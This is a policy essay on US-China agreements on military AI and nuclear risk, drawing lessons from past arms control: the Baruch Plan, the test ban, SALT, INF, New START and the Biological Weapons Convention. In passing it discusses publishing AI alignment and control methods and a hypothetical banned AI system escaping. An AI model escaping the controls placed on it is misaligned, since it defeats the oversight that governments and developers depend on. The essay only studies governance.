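The most immediate objection comes from Bessent, who said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." CAP replies that his reasoning depends on China's refusal, so a Chinese offer might change it, but admits that it might not. Trump's position is unclear. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Euronews reported that he had rejected global AI regulation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He may object to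 worldwide rules more than to a limited arrangement with China, but he also said that he would not accept regulation that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

Definitions are another obstacle. CAP cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different Chinese definitions of "loss of control". CAP is encouraged by a post before the September talks in which the state broadcaster CCTV called for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. This distinction could be a starting point, but Chinese officials could also use it to refuse any topic they considered competitive, including limits on open-weight models.

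The same post demanded that any rules apply equally to American companies and that the US government investigate those companies first. CAP thinks this is mostly happening already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A Chinese negotiator might be less convinced, because the federal government keeps its framework for releasing frontier models secret, which CAP also criticizes.

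CAP's proposal on research is more open to doubt. CAP argues that both sides should publish better alignment and control methods because these give no country a lasting competitive advantage. That is probably true of many ways to monitor an agent. But training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company may want to keep such methods private. CAP's stronger argument is that the United States could benefit even if only American laboratories published, because Chinese developers might use the methods in open-weight models that people download worldwide.

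The briefing on Hugging Face looks like the most realistic of CAP's ideas. Neither government would have to slow its companies or accept a definition in advance, and the discussion would start from events that both can study. The larger request, a joint slowdown, would require each side to believe that the other had slowed down.

### What an uncheckable promise is worth

Only the nuclear sentence has reached level two on the scale of commitments.

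| Statement | Who has published it | Level | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments | 2 | Named offices with a set procedure for exchanging information on how the promise is applied |
| "Prudent and responsible" military AI, 2024 | United States | 1 | A matching Chinese statement |
| Human involvement in major military operations, 2026 | United States, in an interview | 1 | A written statement from both |
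| Human control of AI in general, 2026 | Both, separately and in different words | 1 | One sentence that both endorse |
| A shared definition of loss of control | Neither | None | A confirmed meeting on the subject |

Any of these would be very difficult to verify. To check the nuclear promise, inspectors would need access to another country's nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. To check a rule about target lists, they would need to know how carefully an officer had read the list before approving it. Even if they could inspect the software, its owner could change it with an update the next day.

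The nuclear promise also required little of the governments, because it restated what each had already decided. Governments can often agree on such promises when they can't agree on anything else, and a promise of this kind may still influence what they do next.

The Lima sentence can set a norm. If a Chinese general proposed an automatic launch system today, colleagues could object that Xi had publicly endorsed human control. Other governments could cite the sentence too. A short principle may also make later agreements easier to reach. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits a 1985 sentence on nuclear war with helping to create the conditions for later treaties.

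A principle is more useful if officials then discuss how to apply it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before the Shenzhen summit, argued that a commitment by leaders would be significant if it came with clear instructions to start expert talks. After the Lima sentence, official AI talks did not resume until 2026. Officers could now compare how their forces handle launch orders, target lists and automatic defences. They could describe who must approve an attack without revealing how any weapon works.

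They could also work through possible accidents. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war, and that governments "should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Working through such scenarios would help each side decide which human checks it most wanted the other to keep.

The promise could also affect military doctrine, the guidance that armed forces give their officers. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would protect human judgment and accountability in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them. If the new command's rules specify when a person must approve an attack, the Shenzhen understanding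 may have had some influence, although American commanders have their own reasons for wanting such rules.

A similar change in China would be harder to see because its military publishes less about its rules. Members of Congress and journalists can press the Pentagon to keep Bessent's promise, but Chinese officers face no comparable public scrutiny, and their government has not published the promise. If American planners relied on it and assumed that a Chinese officer would always review a computer's warning before forces responded, they might take risks near the Chinese coast that they would otherwise avoid.

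## When nuclear talks produced agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union usually took years to reach a nuclear agreement, but most of that time passed before both sides were ready to settle. Once they had removed the main obstacle, they finished the text within about a year. The United States and China have never reached that stage. They held one formal round of nuclear arms control talks in November 2023 and none since. Their November 2026 declaration with Russia sets no limits.

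### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it probably had fewer than ten. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material, and its inspectors could enter any country. The Security Council would punish governments that broke the rules, and no permanent member could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system worked.

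Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb. Soviet scientists were in fact building one, and they tested it in August 1949.

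The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent, and by 1948 the commission had reported a deadlock. Baruch made agreement less likely by adding the rule on vetoes, which wasn't in the State Department study he worked from. Even a less demanding plan would probably have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and had little reason to stop while only the United States had one.

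### A test ban without the underground tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. The next month the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. The Soviet government proposed a ban in 1955, and formal talks began in October 1958. The nuclear powers stopped testing during the talks, with no agreed way to check on each other, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

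The talks stalled over underground tests. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering two or three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven. The two sides had also not agreed on what the inspectors could do when they arrived.

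In April 1959, President Eisenhower had suggested getting round the problem by banning only the tests that fallout would reveal. Khrushchev rejected that proposal but accepted a similar one on 2 July 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text in Moscow later that month, and the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

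The negotiators could agree in July mainly because they left out the tests they couldn't check. Other events help explain the timing. The Cuban missile crisis had given both leaders a reason to want an agreement, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping.

The treaty has no inspectors and no reporting duty, and each side samples the air for itself. It would therefore not meet level five on the scale of commitments, which requires agreed means of checking. The three governments did give up atmospheric testing, though not nuclear testing altogether. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, all the later ones underground. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

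### From Glassboro to Moscow

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet leaders were not interested, because the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States and a freeze would have made the American lead permanent.

Johnson tried again in June 1967, when he met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, two weeks after their hotline exchange over the Six-Day War. He and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to limit missile defences. They argued that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and both would end up poorer and no safer. Kosygin thought this was absurd. He said that defending people was moral and attacking them was not. The meeting ended without an agreement.

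A year later the Soviet government agreed to talks on both kinds of weapon. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed them until November 1969. The Soviet negotiators wanted to limit defences first, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would do both together. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two documents. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two small missile defence sites, later reduced to one. An interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

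Two things had changed since 1964. The Soviet Union had roughly doubled its land-based long-range missiles between 1967 and 1970 and overtaken the United States, so a freeze would no longer leave it permanently behind. Both countries also now had satellites that could photograph missile silos from orbit. The 1972 texts rely on these "national technical means" to check compliance, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

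Satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not how many warheads are inside each missile, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both countries then added thousands of warheads within the rules by fitting several to each missile.

The checks caught one important violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States could detect cheating by itself, but it took six years to get the Soviet government to admit it. The treaty survived the dispute and ended in 2002, after the United States withdrew to build wider missile defences.

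### The sentence of 1985 and the treaty of 1987

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used these words in his 1984 State of the Union address (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). In 1987 he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

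The sentence may not have led to the treaty. Reagan had proposed scrapping these missiles in November 1981, four years before the Geneva meeting. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, and came back in March 1985. After Geneva the main obstacle was Gorbachev's demand that Reagan also restrict his programme for missile defences in space. The two leaders' next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, broke down over that demand. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to pursue a deal on these missiles without it, and the treaty was ready by December.

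Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military, and he thought the Soviet Union could be safe without these missiles. His decision in February 1987 explains the timing much better than a sentence from 1985 does. The sentence may still have helped him defend the treaty to his generals, though there is no way to measure that.

Gorbachev also accepted the kind of inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Each side watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in all, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors also stood at the gates of one missile factory in each country for up to 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence, much of it secret, and Russia denied the charge. The treaty ended in August 2019.

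### New START and its expiry

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took much less time. Putin proposed talks in June 2006 on replacing a treaty due to expire in 2009. The Bush administration did not want detailed new limits, but in April 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev told their negotiators to draft a treaty, and the two presidents signed it a year later. The negotiators did not have to design its inspections from scratch, because both sides had been carrying out similar ones for 15 years.

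New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections annually. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits.

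New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so keeping its limits in place required a new agreement or at least a new promise. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) blames the failure to replace it largely on Russia's war in Ukraine and on American fears that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. Putin offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides negotiated. Trump declined, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) considers the refusal a wasted opportunity. The association campaigns for disarmament and so is not neutral, but Rubio's approach had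 indeed produced no negotiations by December.

The less ambitious agreements have lasted longer. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States and Russia still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including notifying each other before certain missile launches.

### How long each agreement took

| Case | First proposal to signature | Main obstacle removed to signature | Means of checking | How long it lasted |
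|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No agreement (proposed June 1946) | Obstacle remained | International ownership and inspectors, as proposed | Never began |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 years 4 months, from April 1954 | 1 month, from July 1963 | Each side's own air samples and sensors | In force since 1963 |
| ABM Treaty and SALT interim agreement | 8 years 4 months, from January 1964 | 1 year, from May 1971 | Each side's own satellites | Nearly 30 years; 5 years |
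| INF Treaty | 6 years, from November 1981 | 9 months, from February 1987 | Inspectors and satellites | 31 years |
| New START | 3 years 9 months, from June 2006 | 1 year, from April 2009 | Inspectors, data exchanges and satellites | 15 years |
| US-China arms control talks | No agreement (one round, November 2023) | Obstacle remained | None agreed | Suspended after 8 months |

The length of the first interval depends on what counts as a proposal. The 1972 agreements came just under five years after Glassboro, the test ban came a little over four years after Eisenhower offered a partial ban, and the INF Treaty came two years after the 1985 sentence.

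The second interval involves even more judgment, because historians choose the turning point knowing the outcome. Still, drafting was rarely the slow part. Negotiators drafted the test ban text in less than two weeks after years of argument about inspections, so a long silence between two governments doesn't mean that their experts have much left to work out.

### One round with China

Mallory Stewart of the US State Department and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry met in Washington on 6 November 2023. It was the first US-Chinese meeting on arms control in nearly five years, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023). The Americans asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical ways of reducing risks, including in space. The Chinese account, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation*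 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), lists many other subjects, such as export controls and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but does not mention the size of China's arsenal.

The United States and China reached no agreement and set no date for another meeting. A senior American official told Reuters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them". Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco a week later that consultations on arms control should continue, but the consultations did not continue.

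On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced it was postponing the next round. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said American arms sales to Taiwan, which China regards as its territory, had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks and that responsibility lay entirely with the United States, as DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports. The State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, replied that China was undermining stability and making an arms race more likely by tying the two issues together.

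*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan that the US government had approved since the November meeting, worth just over a billion dollars in total. The government approved two of them in June 2024, a month before the suspension, and one of those two included drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to help Taiwan buy weapons.

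But the talks had stalled before most of these sales. AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that in January 2024, when the US government had announced only the first package, a White House official was already urging Beijing to respond "to some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction". The sales may have led China to announce the suspension, but they don't fully explain why it hadn't responded earlier.

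Chinese officials' older objection is that the United States and Russia have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm because their arsenals are so much larger. China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. An American negotiator might reply that China's arsenal has more than doubled in five years. A Chinese negotiator could answer that, at the recent rate of about 100 warheads a year, China would need more than three decades to match the American stockpile, which Kuramitsu puts at about 3,800.

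American officials suspect that this objection is partly an excuse. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that China has treated nuclear talks as a way to win concessions on Taiwan (quoted in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News). The 2024 suspension fits his argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that China stops talking about most things when it is angry about Taiwan, as it did with the naval talks in 2022.

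Officials met again in 2026, though less formally, on the edges of larger gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Kommersant's Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Americans wanted an answer to their charge that China had secretly tested a very small nuclear device in 2020, which China denies. They also proposed radiation and seismic sensors at test sites, and advance notice of missile launches.

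CNN's sources also said that Chinese officials had suggested the two countries visit each other's nuclear laboratories. Such a proposal would have been remarkable, given how the laboratories' earlier contacts ended in 1999. But senior Chinese officials denied proposing this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Either somebody misunderstood a private remark or the Chinese government did not want to defend one in public. Either way, the two governments had not agreed on any visits.

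### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration of four short points. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), differs little from the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), except that it names Xi first instead of Trump. The first three points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the three countries reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say they "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

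These three governments had already endorsed the first half of that point, in the same words, with Britain and France in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The 2022 statement also made several points that are absent from the Shenzhen declaration. Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* prints a Spanish text in which the five governments said that nuclear weapons should serve only to defend, deter and prevent war. They also confirmed that they did not target one another, promised to strengthen their own safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use, and named a world without nuclear weapons as the final goal.

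The promised dialogue is only partly new. The five governments have held occasional talks on nuclear matters, known as the P5 process, since 2010, and met most recently in New York in early October 2026. The Arms Control Association finds that these talks have produced no tangible results on disarmament. In Shenzhen, three presidents gave the dialogue their personal backing, which the P5 process never had.

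The declaration sets no date or agenda, names no negotiators, and contains no limits or means of verification. It also omits Xi's proposal for a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). A week after the summit, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that no three-way consultations were planned yet, though the foreign ministries could arrange some themselves (Bashinform, *Ушаков*, 2026).

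Some observers saw a change in China's position, but the evidence for one is weak. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate. But CNN reported that Xi had used the size of the other arsenals to reject three-way talks only two months earlier. And on the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his.

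A more generous view is that the summit should be compared with February, when New START expired and the three governments were not talking as a group. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article, takes this view but reasonably adds that the meeting will prove historic only if the three governments name negotiators at the G20 summit in Miami. Until they do, the declaration is a shared principle at level two and a promise to talk.

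One modest step would be a three-way agreement between the United States, Russia and China on notice of missile launches, which the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two. China rejects calls for new commitments of this kind, but it voluntarily warned the United States and others before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. An agreement would turn an existing practice into an obligation, much as the American and Soviet governments did in 1971.

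### Four conditions, and the cases that lacked them

People often cite four conditions under which rivals can agree: a recent scare, roughly equal forces, checks that each side can make alone, and leaders who can deliver what they promise. Each was present in some of the successes, but cases where one was missing are a better test.

| Case | Recent scare | Rough parity | Checks each side could make alone | Leaders able to deliver |
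|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (failed) | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No | No | Untested |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes, Cuba | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1972 agreements | Not a nuclear one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| INF Treaty | Yes, 1983 | Yes, overall | Not enough alone | Yes |
| New START | No | Yes | Not enough alone | Yes |
| US-China talks, 2023-24 (stalled) | Not a nuclear one | No | For missile sites, but not warheads | Untested |

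**A recent scare** can make leaders more willing to reach an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis did. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack, and Reagan later wrote that he was surprised by how afraid they were. But Obama and Medvedev agreed on New START without a scare. Fear did not produce an agreement in 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Leaders who are frightened into acting may decide that building more weapons is the safest choice.

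Rough parity seems to matter for agreements that cap arsenals but not for those that restrict both sides' conduct equally. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban atmospheric nuclear tests, although the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. That seven-to-one ratio is close to the present one between the United States and China. The test ban put the same restriction on both sides and did not cap either arsenal. Soviet leaders refused a cap in 1964, when they were behind, and accepted one after they had caught up. By this reasoning, China's smaller arsenal is a good explanation for why it rejects limits on arsenal size but a poor one for why it won't promise to announce missile launches.

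A cap can also suit a weaker country if it is high enough. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. If he is right, China could accept that limit without giving up anything it has planned, but other countries might not believe its promise for long without a way to check it.

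**Checks that each side can make alone** allowed the test ban and the 1972 agreements to go ahead without inspectors. The test ban talks are the best evidence for this condition, because the same governments, in the same year, agreed to ban the tests they could detect but not the others. The INF Treaty is the main counterexample. Satellite images could not show whether a factory was still making banned missiles, so the treaty needed inspectors, and Gorbachev let them in. Governments can therefore reach an agreement without this condition if they are willing to be inspected, though few have been willing.

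The same problem divides the United States and China today. The alleged Chinese test in 2020 had the force of about 10 tons of explosive, while Kommersant reports that the international monitoring network can reliably detect about 500 tons. A test that small could leave one country convinced that the other had broken its word, with no way to settle the dispute. The inspections in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would help, but they can't begin until the treaty comes into force, and neither country has ratified it. The US government is setting off non-nuclear explosions in Nevada to improve its own sensors, which suggests that it would rather not depend on China's permission to inspect.

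**Leaders able to deliver** are hard to identify in advance. Kennedy got the test ban through the Senate by 80 votes to 19. President Carter signed a second SALT treaty in June 1979, but asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and never won its approval. Both governments nevertheless kept to most of its limits until 1986. A treaty that the Senate doesn't approve can therefore keep much of its practical effect without legal force, at least for as long as each side finds the limits convenient.

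Trump would need two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and his party lost control of Congress in November 2026. He could make a political promise without the Senate, as he did in Shenzhen, but his successor could drop it. No legislature could stop Xi, but he would have difficulty persuading the Americans that he wants a lasting agreement and will not suspend it over the next arms sale to Taiwan.

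The history suggests that agreement also depends on the two sides separating it from a larger quarrel. Negotiators set aside underground tests in 1963, and Gorbachev set aside missile defences in 1987. But in 1971 the Americans refused to limit missile defences unless the Soviet Union also limited offensive missiles, and they got both limits. Linking two subjects can help if each side wants one of them. In 2024, however, China offered the Americans only a choice between holding arms control talks and arming Taiwan.

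### The talks that nobody remembers

Lists of conditions like these can mislead because they usually come from studying the famous successes. Even if every successful treaty followed a scare, that would not show that scares lead to treaties, because the list would leave out the scares that led nowhere. NATO and the Soviet bloc negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 about reducing their armies in Central Europe. They had roughly balanced forces, permanent delegations and plenty of time, but they never agreed even on how many soldiers the Soviet side had. Few people remember those talks, so they seldom appear in arguments about what makes negotiations succeed.

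The four agreements in the table took almost seven years on average from first proposal to signature, but this average has the same fault because it excludes proposals that never led to an agreement. Trump, for example, has wanted three-way nuclear talks since his first term, which is about as long as that average, but they have not started.

The cases are also less independent than they look, because all four agreements were between Washington and Moscow and each made the next one easier. By 2009 the two governments had experienced inspectors, agreed definitions of a deployed warhead, and diplomats who had spent their careers on arms control. The United States and China have none of these, so they may be more like the American and Soviet governments before 1963 than the American and Russian governments that wrote New START in a year.

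Governments also choose what to negotiate about, and they tend to sign agreements that require them to give up the least, such as a ban on atmospheric tests when they can test underground. The record of past agreements therefore makes cooperation look easier than it would be on harder subjects.

It would also be a mistake to judge talks a failure too early. The Glassboro summit looked like a failure in the summer of 1967. Kosygin had rejected the American proposal outright, no second meeting was planned, and the two countries were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. He agreed to talks within a year or so, mainly because the Soviet Union had more missiles by then. The single round of American-Chinese talks in November 2023 could also lead to further talks, but the gap between the two countries' arsenals was still very large in December 2026.

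## What biological arms control shows about promises without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, joined it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Since the 1980s governments have tried several times to add a way to check compliance, but the only lasting result is a yearly declaration that many members don't submit.

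### From Nixon's speech to a treaty

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, and in February 1970 he extended the pledge to toxins (poisons made by living things). Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile but kept its defensive research, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

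Nixon did not think he was giving up much. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that smaller countries could make biological weapons cheaply.

International talks had stalled because they also covered chemical weapons, which armies valued more. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The Soviet government objected, NTI notes, that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race, but suddenly dropped the objection on 30 March 1971. The American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts that August. The UN General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to Tuzmukhamedov, a Russian professor of international law. Governments began signing on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after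 Nixon's speech, and the convention took effect in March 1975. China joined in 1984.

In 1971 the negotiators moved quickly by banning biological weapons and postponing chemical ones, which were harder to agree on. Their predecessors had also narrowed the 1963 test ban, but they did it by leaving out the tests they couldn't check, whereas the 1971 ban covered the weapons that were harder to check. Governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons two decades later.

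### A ban on purposes

The convention bans any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful or protective justification, along with equipment for using it as a weapon. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government can't justify storing tonnes of it. Because the rule doesn't depend on a list of forbidden germs, it also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so the treaty doesn't go out of date when the science changes.

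However, an inspector has to judge why someone is doing the work, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) mentions that officials once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

Soviet leaders would not accept inspectors on their territory. American and British officials doubted that inspectors could find a small secret laboratory anyway, and the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that suspects a violation can therefore only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

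A 2001 article from the Acronym Institute accuses most members of wanting biological disarmament "on the cheap". That fairly describes 1971, but the alternative then was probably no treaty.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet government expanded its weapons work soon after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but employed thousands of scientists to develop weapons. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, estimated that the whole programme, including the military's laboratories, employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. One factory in Kazakhstan was designed to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of being ordered to start.

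On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

The American government asked for an explanation in March 1980, while the convention's members were in Geneva for their first review of the treaty. The Soviet delegation repeated the story about meat. When American officials used the convention's consultation clause to ask for more information, the Soviet government replied that the outbreak was a domestic health matter. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action.

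American scientists disagreed about what had happened. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with medical evidence for the meat story, and some respected specialists found it plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak, and that animals had died further along the same line. It published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the accident.

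President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had already admitted in early 1992 that the weapons programme had continued in breach of the convention. That May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Russian officials have since backed away from much of this.

The most important evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme in detail. Satellites had photographed some of the buildings, but the images couldn't show what was being grown inside.

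Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted. He had reasons to justify his past, so his account warrants some caution. But officials who were breaking an unchecked promise would plausibly suspect their rivals of doing the same.

Soviet officials could not explain the Sverdlovsk accident honestly without admitting a treaty violation. If the United States and China banned some kind of AI system and one then escaped, the government responsible would face the same problem. A channel for reporting AI accidents may therefore work better if governments keep it separate from any list of prohibitions.

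### American, British and Russian visits

After Pasechnik defected, American and British leaders pressed the Soviet government in private, and in January 1991 it let their experts into four Biopreparat institutes. The hosts kept some rooms closed and said the odder equipment was for civilian research. At the Vektor institute in Siberia, a staff member told a British visitor that the institute was working on smallpox, which the hosts denied.

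In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to let one another visit their civilian biological sites, and then to work out how to visit military ones. American and British teams went to several Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At a veterinary vaccine plant in Pokrov they found reinforced bunkers and incubators for thousands of eggs, in which workers could have grown viruses for weapons.

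Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain. One was a plant in Indiana that the American army had built in the Second World War to make biological weapons and that Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Russians claimed that it was still fit for weapons production. The Americans thought this was absurd, but both sides based their suspicions on much the same kind of evidence, an old plant with more capacity than its current work seemed to need. The two sides had not agreed in advance on what would settle such a question.

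The talks broke down over the military laboratories. Russian negotiators demanded equal access to American military sites, including some abroad, while the Americans and British thought the talks were meant to confirm that Russia had ended its programme. The talks had faded away by about 1996. Western inspectors have never been inside Russia's main military biological laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk.

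The visits produced real information. They happened because Russia was weak and its new president wanted Western help, and they stopped when the host had to show its most secret sites. Chinese officials would probably make the same demand for equal access in any AI inspections, and most of the American sites would belong to private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The yearly declarations

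In 1986 the convention's members agreed to send each other information every year, and in 1991 they expanded the list. A government is supposed to declare:

- its high-security laboratories and its biological defence programme;
- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- its policy on publishing research, and its relevant laws;
- any offensive or defensive weapons work since 1946;
- factories that make human vaccines.

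The returns are only politically binding. About 20 governments took part in the first round in 1987. By the early 2010s about 70 did, some two-fifths of the members. By the early 2020s participation was still only a little over half, even though the returns consist mostly of lists of buildings.

Some governments send detailed reports and publish them, while others leave sections blank, copy the previous year's answers, or let only other governments read their reports. The convention's support office has only a handful of staff, who collect the reports but have no authority to check them.

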